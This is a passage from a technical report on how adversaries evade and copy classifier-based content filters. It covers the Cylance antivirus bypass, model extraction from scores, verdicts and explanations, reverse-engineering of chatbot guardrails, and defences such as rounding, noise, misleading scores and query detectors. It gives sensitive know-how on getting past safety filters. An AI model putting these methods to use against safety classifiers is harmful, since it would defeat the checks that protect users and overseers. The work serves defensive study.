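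Images are closer than text to the continuous features for which Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can get as near as they like to the smallest change that passes the filter. A pixel's brightness can change by an amount no viewer would notice, and a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 such values. A word is either there or not, so changes to text come in larger steps, and a reader sees each one. Continuous changes also make scores more informative, because an adversary can measure the effect of a very small adjustment before making a larger one. Query counts from image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to text filters. The difference between the number of queries needed with scores and with verdicts alone may be larger or smaller for text, depending on how far a typical edit moves the score.

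### What the log contributed in the Cylance case

In July 2019, the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way past the antivirus software of Cylance, then part of BlackBerry. The software judged program files rather than text or images, but it worked like many content filters. It used a neural network to compute a score from a file's features, then used the score to determine whether the file counted as malicious.

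According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers began by switching on detailed logging, which made the software record its scores. By testing various files, they found that the scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered version of a well-known hacking tool scored −852.

They then took apart the product. Cylance had shipped the model with the software, so the researchers had a complete copy on their own computer, and they found a way to run its scoring function directly. The function gave the hacking tool a score of −0.852764, which the log had shown as −852. They also learned that the model used 7,000 features, some of which were influential and easy to alter without affecting what a program did. After they changed those features, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999, almost the best possible.

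The same kind of change got all ten of the leading malware samples of May 2019 past Cylance's software, along with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said the analysis, the bypass and the article about it took roughly a week.

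Skylight Cyber suspected that the weakness came from an effort to remove false positives. The product contained a list of exceptions, apparently added to stop mistakes on particular families of programs. The researchers guessed that later training had made the model too likely to accept files that resembled those programs, which would lead to false negatives.

Cylance released a fix within days that added checks for tampering, limited how far a few features could dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought an attacker could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, because attacks had succeeded on similar models that recognise faces or guide self-driving cars. But it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

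The log contributed little to the result. It showed the researchers early on that a numerical score existed and later confirmed that they were running the scoring function correctly, which probably saved them time. But they could get the same score from the shipped model as often as they liked, without the company being able to see their tests. The model also contained the features and their weights, which were not in the log. The decisive change moved the score almost from one end of the scale to the other, so a verdict without a score would have shown just as clearly that the change worked.

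The log would have mattered more if Cylance had kept the model on its own servers and still returned a score for every file. The researchers would then have had to infer the influential features from many queries, and each score would have helped them. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they had also tried to get a competitor's product, and that they chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download.

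## How outputs let an adversary copy a filter

Skylight Cyber could test its changes in private because Cylance had shipped its model to customers. A provider can prevent this by keeping its filter on its own servers, but an adversary may still be able to build a copy from the filter's outputs. In model extraction, the adversary sends many queries, records the outputs, and uses them to work out the filter's parameters or to train a new classifier to reproduce them.

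The adversary can study a copy without sending more queries that the provider could see. A copy can also produce scores when the original returns only verdicts, so the adversary can measure how much each change to a prohibited message helps it get past the filter, and send only the most promising versions to the real one. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes two other motives for copying a model, which are to avoid paying for queries and to learn about the private data used to train the original.

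*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes between thieves who want an accurate classifier and adversaries who want one that agrees with the original. For evasion, the copy should reproduce the filter's mistakes too, because those mistakes let prohibited content through, but it doesn't have to match the filter perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues describe another team's attack on neural networks, in which about 80% agreement was enough to give inputs that fooled the copy a high chance of fooling the original.

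A copy can also agree with a filter on most requests without catching any that the filter blocks. At a threshold of 0.7, the writing website blocked 184 of 10,000 requests, so a copy that allowed everything would agree with the filter on 98% of them.

### A linear filter with 1,000 features

Suppose a linear filter has 1,000 continuous features, each between 0 and 1, and computes the score

*s* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

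where *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. It blocks a message when *s* reaches the threshold *t*. The adversary knows what the features are, but not the weights or the constant.

If the filter returns exact scores, 1,001 queries give the adversary enough equations to solve for all the weights and the constant, by the *D* + 1 formula given earlier. If the provider keeps the threshold secret, the adversary can locate it closely with about ten more queries.

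With verdicts alone, the adversary has to find the value at which each feature changes the decision. Suppose the filter allows a message whose features are all zero, and starts to block it when feature *i* alone reaches the value *c*ᵢ. At that point *b* + *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ = *t*, so

*w*ᵢ = (*t* − *b*) / *c*ᵢ.

Each query can halve the range in which *c*ᵢ must lie. Ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width, so measuring all 1,000 features this precisely takes 10,000 queries. The adversary still doesn't know *t* − *b*, so it can't calculate the filter's scores. But a copy that blocks a message whenever Σ *x*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ ≥ 1 will give the same verdicts, except where small errors in the measured values of *c*ᵢ change the result.

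No method can guarantee this precision with fewer than 10,000 queries, because choosing one of 1,024 positions for each of 1,000 features takes 10,000 bits of information, and each verdict provides at most one bit.

The percentage errors are largest for the features with the largest weights. If a feature triggers the filter at a value of 0.5, an uncertainty of 1/1,024 in that value changes the feature's estimated weight by about 0.2%. If the feature triggers the filter at 0.01, the same uncertainty changes the estimate by about 10%. Halving the uncertainty for every feature takes another 1,000 queries.

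The example assumes that the adversary can set each feature to any value, that each feature can trigger a block on its own, and that the filter never changes. The figure for scores also assumes that the filter doesn't round its scores. The first assumption doesn't hold for words, because they have no range of values for the adversary to halve.

### Copying models hosted by Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested model extraction on two commercial services available in 2016, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. Customers uploaded data, trained a model on it and then queried the model. The researchers trained their own models as stand-ins for other people's. Both services returned a confidence value with each predicted class, to 16 significant digits at Amazon and five decimal places at BigML.

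Amazon's models used logistic regression, which turns a linear score *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anyone who sees *p* can recover the linear score as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the method for the linear filter works here too. Amazon also sorted numerical features into bins before using them, so the attack used some of its queries to find the bin boundaries.

BigML's models were decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input and give the same class and confidence value to every input that ends at the same point, called a leaf. The confidence value often identifies the leaf, so the team could work out the tests by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new value, even though there was no equation to solve. BigML also accepted queries with missing features, which let the team reconstruct the tree from the top down, usually with fewer queries.

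| Service | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Synthetic points in two circles | 278 | 28 s |
| Amazon | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 s |
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Census records | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Survey of steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

All six copies agreed with the originals on 100% of the tested inputs. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so even the census model cost 15 cents to copy.

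The target most like a content filter was a spam classifier from BigML's public gallery, which the team downloaded and queried on its own computers. The classifier was a decision tree with 219 leaves but only 78 different combinations of class and confidence, so many leaves returned the same output. Using queries that left out some features, the team needed 21,808 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.7% of the test data. Without such queries, it needed 42,324 and reached only 87.2% agreement.

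### Rounding or withholding the confidence values

The team then repeated the experiments without confidence values, mostly by training copies on the predicted classes. The table gives the average number of queries across several datasets. The team ran these tests locally, not on the commercial services.

| Model | Queries with confidence values | Agreement | Queries with classes only | Agreement |
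|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | Over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Without the values, copying therefore took 20 to 100 times as many queries. For two-class models, the team also tried Lowd and Meek's boundary-search method. It took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 for each unknown, compared with ten in the 1,000-feature example, probably because it located the boundary much more precisely.

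These ratios matter less when queries are cheap. At Amazon's 2016 price, copying the 1,000-feature filter would cost about ten cents if it returned scores and about a dollar if it returned only verdicts. Withholding scores would protect the filter only if the provider noticed the extra queries or limited their number.

Rounding the confidence values hindered copying less than withholding them. On logistic regression with several classes, values with four or five decimal places were as useful to the team as unrounded ones. Values with two or three places made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies trained on classes alone. Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding because it makes different leaves look the same. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four places made copying far less successful, but two trees required rounding to two places for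 the same effect.

OpenAI's unrounded moderation scores resemble the detailed outputs that made copying easy in 2016. Bedrock's new scores move in steps of 0.2, which is much coarser than anything Tramèr and colleagues tested, so their results don't show how much protection those steps give.

### Why neural filters are harder to copy

The equations for a neural network cannot be solved directly, so a program has to start from a guess and improve it gradually. The resulting copy may fit the recorded answers but differ from the original on other inputs. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters using 11,125 queries that returned confidence values, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

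An approximate copy took far fewer queries. After 1,112 queries, about one for every two parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of the test data. Agreement fell to 94.3% on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible inputs, so the copy was less reliable on unusual inputs, which are the kind an adversary is likely to send.

Verdicts helped less with neural networks than with linear models. Linear models have flat boundaries, so a few well-chosen points on the boundary determine the rest. A network's boundary can bend anywhere, and choosing queries near it gave the team little advantage over random queries.

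Today's filters are also much larger. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has about 360,000 times as many parameters as that network, so copying it at one query for every two parameters would take 400 million queries. A realistic adversary would instead train an existing language model to imitate the filter's answers. The number of queries would then depend on how closely the language model's answers already matched the filter's, and on how close a copy the adversary wanted.

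Later experiments on images show how many queries an adversary with no suitable data can need. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, cites a method that generates its own images and learns from the target's scores. The method used 20 million queries to produce a copy that classified 81% of small colour photographs correctly.

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report copying the safeguards of three commercial chatbots for less than $85 each, with a match rate above 0.92. However, this rate comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values and doesn't measure how often the copy and the original block the same messages.

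### How explanations speed up copying

Some explanations contain far more information about a filter than its score does. A gradient lists how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly, and programs can display it as a heat map over an image. For the 1,000-feature filter, the gradient is the list of weights. A single query would reveal all of them, and the adversary could then calculate the constant from the score returned with it.

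*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this result to networks with one hidden layer. The number of gradient queries needed to copy a network with *h* hidden units and *d* input features grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of *d*. With scores alone, the number grows at least as fast as *d* × *h*, because each score is a single number while each gradient contains *d* numbers.

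The team also compared copies of image classifiers trained on both gradients and outputs with copies trained on outputs alone. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, and after 1,000 with outputs alone. For the same type of network trained on colour photographs, copying took 100 queries with gradients instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. These accuracies measure how often the copy classified images correctly, which isn't quite the same as how often it agreed with the original.

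Averaging the gradients over slightly altered images made practically no difference. The adversary could also use random noise instead of realistic images. Ten noise queries with gradients produced a digit classifier that was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for 10,000 noise queries without gradients.

In a study by Aïvodji and colleagues, each query to the target model returned a prediction and a counterfactual, a slightly altered version of the input that gets the opposite prediction. The adversary therefore got an example on each side of the decision boundary, usually close to it. The targets were small neural networks trained on tabular personal data. The table compares copies made this way with copies trained on predictions alone.

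| Prediction task | Agreement after 100 queries | Agreement after 1,000 queries | Ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | 89% | 94–95% | 81% after 8,059 queries |
| Reoffending | 87–89% | 92–94% | 71–85% after 1,192 queries |
| Credit default | 97% | 98–99% | 89% after 4,948 queries |

An adversary who sent random records because they knew nothing about the distribution of the income data reached only 84 to 86% with 1,000 queries. Returning several different counterfactuals per query, which gives honest users more choice, improved the copies further.

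The benefit of counterfactuals may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the ordinary copies were surprisingly poor. Tramèr and colleagues had copied neural networks almost perfectly without explanations, although with more queries and different data. Oksuz and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend on how strong the ordinary method is, and recommend changing only the explanation.

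According to Oksuz and colleagues, one team has since recovered decision trees and random forests exactly from counterfactuals, and another has done the same for linear classifiers. With gradients, copying the photograph classifier took 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million. Other explanations helped much less. Adding feature-importance maps to predictions raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points. A team using LIME and SHAP copied a small medical classifier in 100 queries, but maps of individual pixels gave it too little information to copy image classifiers.

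Counting queries can make copying a filter from its explanations look more efficient than it is. LIME and SHAP run the model many times to produce one explanation, so a service that counts it as one query may be revealing the results of hundreds of runs. Adversaries can also build rough explanations from ordinary predictions. One team did this when the service returned no explanations and kept part of the advantage that explanations give.

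The 13 copying studies in the review used images, tables and graphs, not text, so it is uncertain how much highlighted words would help someone copy a text filter. The commercial filters compared earlier don't return gradients, word weights or counterfactuals, and a stock sentence that repeats the category gives an adversary no extra help in copying a filter. Offering counterfactuals would also create a more direct problem, because a counterfactual for a blocked message is already a version that passes.

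### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint's email filter, Email Protection, wrote scores into the headers of the messages it checked. In March 2020, the US standards institute NIST published an entry about this in its database of software flaws. The entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), states that anyone who collected the scores could build a copy of Proofpoint's classifier and use it to write emails that scored better, with the goal of delivering malicious mail. It covers versions up to 8 September 2019 and links to code and conference slides.

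The headers normally go to the recipient, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how a sender could obtain them. If the filter passed on a message for an address that didn't exist, a mail server behind it might return the message to the sender with the scores still in the headers. The sender could then collect scores without an account or access to anyone's inbox.

Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. It made several arguments for why a copy would be of limited use:

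- The copied score was an interim one, and the product didn't use it directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said that this engine was not susceptible to the technique.
- The copied engine looked only for spam, while other parts of the product handled viruses and malware.

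In its reply, Proofpoint doesn't dispute that someone could build the copy. In the technical code behind its rating, it marked the report as confirmed and working attack code as available. It also recorded a minor loss of confidentiality and no other damage, so the low rating accounts for the leaked scores but not for unwanted mail that might get through because of them.

Proofpoint's strongest argument concerns its newer engine. If that engine scores the same message differently for each recipient, a copy built from returned mail may not reliably predict how it will score mail sent to someone else. The newer engine didn't protect customers who used only the older one, and the company offered no test results to support its claim.

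The other arguments are weaker. An interim score can still help an adversary if messages that score well on it usually pass the whole filter. Frequent updates make a copy outdated only if they change the weights it relies on, and Proofpoint didn't say how much of the model changed every five minutes. If most of the weights stayed the same for weeks, a copy would keep most of its value over that time.

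But NIST doesn't show that the attack worked against a complete installation either. Its short description doesn't say how closely the copy matched the original or how many rewritten emails reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that scores in headers can be enough to copy part of a commercial filter, but much weaker evidence that the copy was enough to defeat the whole product.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses before passing it on, which would keep the scores from returning to strangers. Customers could also remove the header. The company said that removing it would not make the filter less effective, but that customers used it to see scoring results in their other systems.

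## What is gained and lost by returning less detail

Proofpoint's customers could remove the scores from their mail headers, but then they couldn't see the scores either. Similarly, when a provider returns less detail to keep it from adversaries, all its operators lose that detail too. The provider can withhold scores, make them coarser, merge categories, or return deliberately wrong numbers. Some of these options hurt operators far more than adversaries.

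### What security catalogues recommend

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, includes a measure called "Passive AI Output Obfuscation" ("Passive ML Output Obfuscation" in an older copy, CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*). PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists it among the defences against adversaries who study a model's outputs. The list also includes keeping models off customers' devices, which would have denied Skylight Cyber its private copy of Cylance's model.

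OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, advises developers in *Input threats* to "obscure confidence" by rounding confidence values, reporting coarse ranges or removing the values entirely. Where users need the values, as in medical decision support, it still recommends giving as little detail as the task allows, for instance by rounding or adding noise.

OWASP also lists limits to returning less detail. Adversaries can estimate a hidden confidence value by varying an input slightly, and some attacks need only labels. The output can also become less useful. Returning less detail can resemble gradient masking, which hides how to lower a score without making the classifier harder to fool. OWASP calls gradient masking fragile when used alone and advises developers to test how much protection they get.

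### Verdicts without scores

When Lowd and Meek's spam filters returned no scores, the adversary couldn't see which edits helped, so the median search took 5 to 25 times as long.

A filter that returns only verdicts still reveals something about the score. Suppose it blocks messages that score above a threshold of 0.5, and small random rewordings move a message's score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the message scores 0.55, about 16% of the rewordings pass. At 0.60 about 2% pass, and at 0.70 only about one in 30,000. The share that passes is therefore a rough substitute for the score, but only near the threshold.

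Verdicts can be almost as useful as scores for copying a classifier. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports copying six image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. Under the strongest of its four attacks, returning only the predicted class instead of all the probabilities made the copy 0.2 percentage points less accurate for photographs in ten classes. The largest drop was 23.4 points, for photographs of 200 bird species. Most filters have few categories, so they are probably closer to the ten-class case.

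Tramèr and colleagues found a much larger effect, needing 20 to 100 times as many queries without scores, but they were aiming for near-perfect agreement with the original model. An adversary who can send 50,000 queries and accepts a rough copy may lose very little when a filter stops returning scores.

The operator's loss is more certain, because the writing website could no longer use its log to compare thresholds or sort requests for human review.

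### Levels and rounded scores

Levels give the operator more information than a verdict does, but they can still prevent it from setting the threshold it needs. Suppose the filter reports every score from 0.5 up to 0.75 as "high" and anything above that as "very high". The website can block both levels or only the upper one, but it can't set a threshold of 0.7. Suppose also that 60 of the 10,000 requests score from 0.7 up to 0.75, and 20 of those break the rules. The table counts each missed violation as heavily as ten wrongful blocks.

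| Threshold | Violations missed | Acceptable requests blocked | Total harm | Possible with these levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 297 | 377 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 15 | 99 | 249 | No |
| 0.75 | 35 | 59 | 409 | Yes |

The best threshold is 0.7, but the website has to use 0.5, which wrongly blocks 198 more requests. Its moderators couldn't discover the problem from the log. If they labelled all 265 "high" requests, they would find that 27 (about 10%) break the rules, but not that 20 of those 27 are among the 60 requests with the highest scores.

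The problem is more where the levels begin than how few there are. The next table shows how often an adversary would notice an edit that changes the score by 0.06, calculated with the earlier formula (change size divided by step width).

| What the filter reports | Chance that the edit changes the report | Can the operator choose between 0.5 and 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Score with two decimals | 100% | Yes |
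| Score rounded down to one decimal | 60% | Yes |
| Steps starting at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 30% | Yes |
| Levels starting at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 24% | No |

Steps of 0.2 in the right places hide almost as much from the adversary as the levels do, and they let the website avoid the 198 wrongful blocks. Another operator might need the steps elsewhere, so a provider could let each operator choose where the steps start.

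Operators rarely need fine scores, so they lose very little if the filter drops most of the decimals. The website's choice between 0.5 and 0.7 depended on only seven violations, so its operators could never tell from the log whether 0.70 was better than 0.71. An adversary, however, can use every digit, because the filter gives the same message the same score each time.

Rounding also protects less than the table suggests. An adversary can combine several edits until together they change the rounded score, or start from a message just above a rounding step, where a small edit is enough to change it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even values rounded to two or three decimals were much more useful for copying a model than class labels alone.

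If a provider hid only the scores that help with evasion, the website would lose the part of the log it needed most. Those scores are mainly the ones above the threshold, since a message below it has already passed, and the website found its 198 wrongful blocks among the scores above 0.5.

### One category and one refusal message

If a filter reports every match as a "policy violation", the adversary doesn't learn which category's score to lower. This matters when a message matches several categories, but the adversary can usually guess the category because they know what they wrote. The list of categories is also hard to keep secret. According to an ATLAS entry on PromptRiskDB, adversaries can learn what kinds of output a model gives from repeated queries or from its documentation. AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI all publish their categories.

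Operators lose more than adversaries when a filter returns less detail. The developer whose Polish banking question was refused on Azure could rule out four filters because the record named a fifth. If the record had given only one broad category, the developer might have spent days adjusting severity thresholds that had nothing to do with the refusal.

A uniform refusal message shows end users the same words whichever part of the system stopped the request, so an adversary cannot tell from the wording whether the filter or the chatbot refused. Response times and broken-off answers might still reveal this. The operator loses no information if the full report still reaches its log, so this option works best when operators see more than end users.

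The novelist, however, no longer knows whether to reword the scene or contest the decision. This can hurt the operator too, because a novelist who thinks the chatbot itself declined has no reason to report a filter error, and the operator may never learn of the false positive.

### Random noise

Noise makes each score slightly wrong in a way the adversary can't predict. Suppose the provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an edit lowers a message's true score by 0.06. An adversary who compares one noisy score from before the edit with one from after will see a lower score only about 66% of the time.

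Averaging weakens this protection. If the noise is independent for each query, the average of *n* scores for the same message has a standard deviation of

*σ* / √*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single score. With 25 queries for each version, the noise falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the adversary identifies the better version about 98% of the time. The comparison now takes 50 queries instead of two. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of repeats needed.

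If the provider always returns the same noisy score for the same message, an adversary can't average out the noise by resending the message. But the adversary can still average the scores of trivially different versions, because each has its own noise.

Noise has little effect on the operator's totals over thousands of requests, but it makes individual scores unreliable. It does more damage if the filter also bases its verdict on the noisy score. With a threshold of 0.7, a prohibited message whose true score is 0.78 would pass about 21% of the time, and someone who sent it ten times would have a 91% chance of getting it through at least once. The filter would also block the novelist's scene, whose true score is 0.62, about one time in five.

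In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers with noise added to each image before classification, so the noise could change the predicted class as well as the score. Each attack had up to 10,000 queries per image. They also tested adversaries who knew about the noise and averaged five or ten answers for each version of an image. The table shows how often two of the seven attacks failed.

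| Attack | Photographs | No averaging | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, which keeps random changes that help | Small | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square | Large | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| NES, which estimates the gradient | Small | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES | Large | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Averaging cut the failure rate of Square by more than half. It helped NES much less, and made it slightly less effective on large photographs, probably because repeating queries left fewer for testing new versions. Even with ten times as many queries to allow for the averaging, NES still failed on 69.1% of the large photographs. How well noise defends against averaging therefore depends on the attack and on how many queries the adversary can make.

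The noise also reduced one classifier's accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on small photographs, and another's from 74.9% to 73.0% on large ones.

### Scores altered on purpose

A provider can also calculate errors that mislead the adversary. If the same message always gets the same error, averaging doesn't remove it.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, called GCD. For each query, it works out which changes to the image would lower the classifier's confidence, then alters the returned probabilities to lead the adversary toward different changes, while keeping the most likely class the same. The team compared it with other protections on small photographs, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the results for one version of the Square attack.

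| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | None |
| Noise added to the image | 80.5% | 1% |
| Noise added to the output | 64.1% | 0.6% |
| Random rescaling of the output (RLS) | 47.3% | 0% |
| An older method of misleading scores (AAA) | 43.4% | 0.1% |
| GCD | 30.7% | 0% |

On a different classifier, the team tested two adversaries who adapted to such defences. One averaged ten answers, and the other reversed direction when its progress stalled. The more successful of the two beat AAA on 40.5% of images, RLS on 36.2% and GCD on 30.1%. Averaging was unlikely to work against GCD, which contains no randomness. An adversary could do better against GCD by ignoring the scores. GCD leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it does not protect against a search that uses only verdicts.

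GCD would also make a filter's scores much less useful to an operator. On large photographs, it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average. With only two outcomes, "safe" and "unsafe", a change of that size would move the score by 0.29, which is more than the distance between the website's two thresholds. GCD might not even confuse the adversary, because according to the paper's formula, it needs at least three classes to change the direction that the scores reveal. With two, it can only weaken the signal in that direction.

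Orekondy and colleagues altered a model's outputs to prevent adversaries from copying it, rather than to prevent evasion. Their method estimates how each answer would change the weights of a copy in training, then adjusts the returned probabilities to push those weights in the wrong direction. The provider can't see the adversary's copy, so it uses one of its own models as a stand-in.

For handwritten digits, the method reduced the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% under the strongest attack, while the original classifier lost less than one percentage point. For bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the original lost two points. Random noise protected the original equally well only by making it far less accurate. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which describes a later copying attack, reports that one setting of this defence lowered the accuracy of a classifier of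 small photographs from 91.56% to 89.45%.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested ways around their defence, such as repeating queries, cropping or flipping the images, and training a different type of model. The most effective was to discard the probabilities and train the copy on the predicted classes. This could restore the copy's full accuracy when the defence never changed the predicted class, but the copy still lost nine points of accuracy when the defence could change it. The remaining protection therefore came from wrong classifications, which in a content filter would be wrongful blocks and missed violations.

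If a provider alters scores without telling operators, they will set thresholds using false numbers. But if it gives operators the true scores, an adversary with a developer account can get them too.

None of these experiments used a text filter. Changing one word usually moves a score more than slightly changing one pixel, so hiding the effect of an edit to a text would probably take larger errors in the score. Those errors would also make the operator's log less accurate.

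### Whether secrecy is worth the cost

The main objection to hiding scores is that it doesn't fix the classifier's mistakes. A prohibited message that passes when the scores are visible also passes when they are hidden. Cryptographers expect a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They can rely on a secret key because each additional bit doubles the work of guessing it, while hiding a filter's scores multiplied the work by only 5 to 100 in the spam and copying experiments. OWASP also points out that an adversary with a similar model can prepare an attack without querying the target, and hiding scores can't slow that down.

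Secrecy can also make a weak filter look strong. If a filter returns only verdicts, attacks that rely on scores will fail in testing, however fragile the classifier is. Testers should therefore have the scores even if nobody else does, so that the developer can measure the classifier separately from the effect of hiding its output.

Hiding a filter's scores can help because adversaries have limited time and money. In an OWASP example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. If visible scores cut that to 1,000 queries, the attack would take 17 hours, so hiding them would give the provider six more days to notice it.

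This reply is convincing only when queries are slow, expensive or likely to attract attention. Copying the 1,000-feature filter from verdicts alone would have taken about 10,000 queries, which cost one dollar at Amazon's 2016 price. An adversary who could send that many unnoticed would lose little by not seeing the scores.

A provider can also combine less informative outputs with a stronger classifier. Qin and colleagues tested this on small photographs, against adversaries who used averaging when it helped. The Square attack failed on 11.6% of images when noise was the only defence, and on 49.9% when the only defence was training the classifier on adversarial examples. With both defences and more noise, it failed on 73.0%. Training worked better than noise against most of the attacks, but noise alone worked better against the ECO attack.

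The combination reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 96.6% to 87.4%. If the writing website's filter lost as much accuracy, it would make about 920 more mistakes in 10,000 requests, over four times the 198 wrongful blocks its operators wanted to avoid.

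## Detecting and charging for repeated probing

A provider can return full reports but make it slow, risky or expensive to collect thousands of them. It can limit how fast an account sends queries, look for suspicious patterns across queries, suspend accounts that seem to be probing, or charge for refused requests.

### Rate limits and suspended accounts

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time, which slows a search but doesn't stop it. At one query per minute, the longer of the UK AI Security Institute's two searches, which used about 800,000 queries, would have taken a single account 18 months. But the same limit would allow the writing website only 1,440 requests a day, so limits for business customers have to be much higher. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) report in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that Google's image service allowed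 each user 1,800 queries per minute at the time. At that rate, 800,000 queries take less than eight hours.

An adversary can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. OWASP therefore suggests a second cap on all accounts together, and identity checks or other hurdles to getting new accounts. But an adversary who uses up the overall cap shuts out honest customers too.

Suspending an account forces the adversary to get a new one each time the provider catches them, but it also makes the provider's mistakes more serious. If one end user probes the filter through the writing website, the provider may see only the website's account, and suspending it would cut off every novelist on the site. The website can reduce this risk by setting its own limit for each end user.

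### A detector of similar queries, step by step

Someone who edits a message or an image little by little sends many queries that resemble one another. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for this pattern in queries to an image classifier. It works in four steps:

1. **Store.** A neural network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, and the detector saves the list under the user's account for a limited time. The network has learned to give similar lists to similar pictures, even if someone has shifted, rotated or brightened one of them.
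2. **Compare.** When a new image arrives, the detector measures the distance from its list to every saved list from the same account. It then averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. **Raise an alarm.** The detector flags the image if the average is below a threshold.
4. **Respond.** The provider bans the account and clears its history. It can delay the ban by a random number of queries so that the adversary can't tell which one caused it.

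In symbols, the detector raises an alarm when

(1/50) Σ ‖*e* − *e*ᵢ‖ < *τ*,

where *e* is the new list, *e*₁ to *e*₅₀ are the 50 nearest saved lists and *τ* is the threshold. Suppose *τ* is 1.5. A customer who sends unrelated holiday photographs might have an average distance of 4, which is well above the threshold. An adversary who has already sent 50 slightly different versions of one photograph might have an average of 0.2, and the next version would trigger the alarm.

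Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training images would cause an alarm if one user sent them all in random order. With 50,000 training images, that is about 50 false alarms. Since a single alarm is enough for a ban, a busy customer could lose several accounts even at this low rate, and they acknowledge that a real service may need a lower one.

### What the early experiments found

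Chen and colleagues tested the detector on small colour photographs with two attacks that use only the predicted class. The Boundary attack needed about 14,700 queries per image and caused 288 alarms. NES needed about 325,000 queries and caused 6,377 alarms. Both attacks caused one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector can't raise alarms more often than that, because it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison.

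The attacks still succeeded on every image, but an adversary would have needed a new account after each alarm. The team also tried disguising the queries, and the most effective disguise cut the number of alarms to 97 per successful attack and worked on 76% of images. The protection therefore depends on the price of an account. At $10 each, 97 accounts cost $970, but the bans are only a nuisance to an adversary who can open accounts for free.

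A year later, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) proposed *Blacklight*, a detector that doesn't depend on accounts. It rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into short overlapping segments and computes a code from each. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint and compares them with the fingerprints of earlier queries from all users. If more than 25 codes match those of any one earlier image, the provider rejects the query but leaves the account open. An honest customer who triggers a false alarm therefore loses one answer rather than access to the whole service.

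The team compared the two detectors on small photographs, assuming an adversary who simply continues from another account after a ban.

| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
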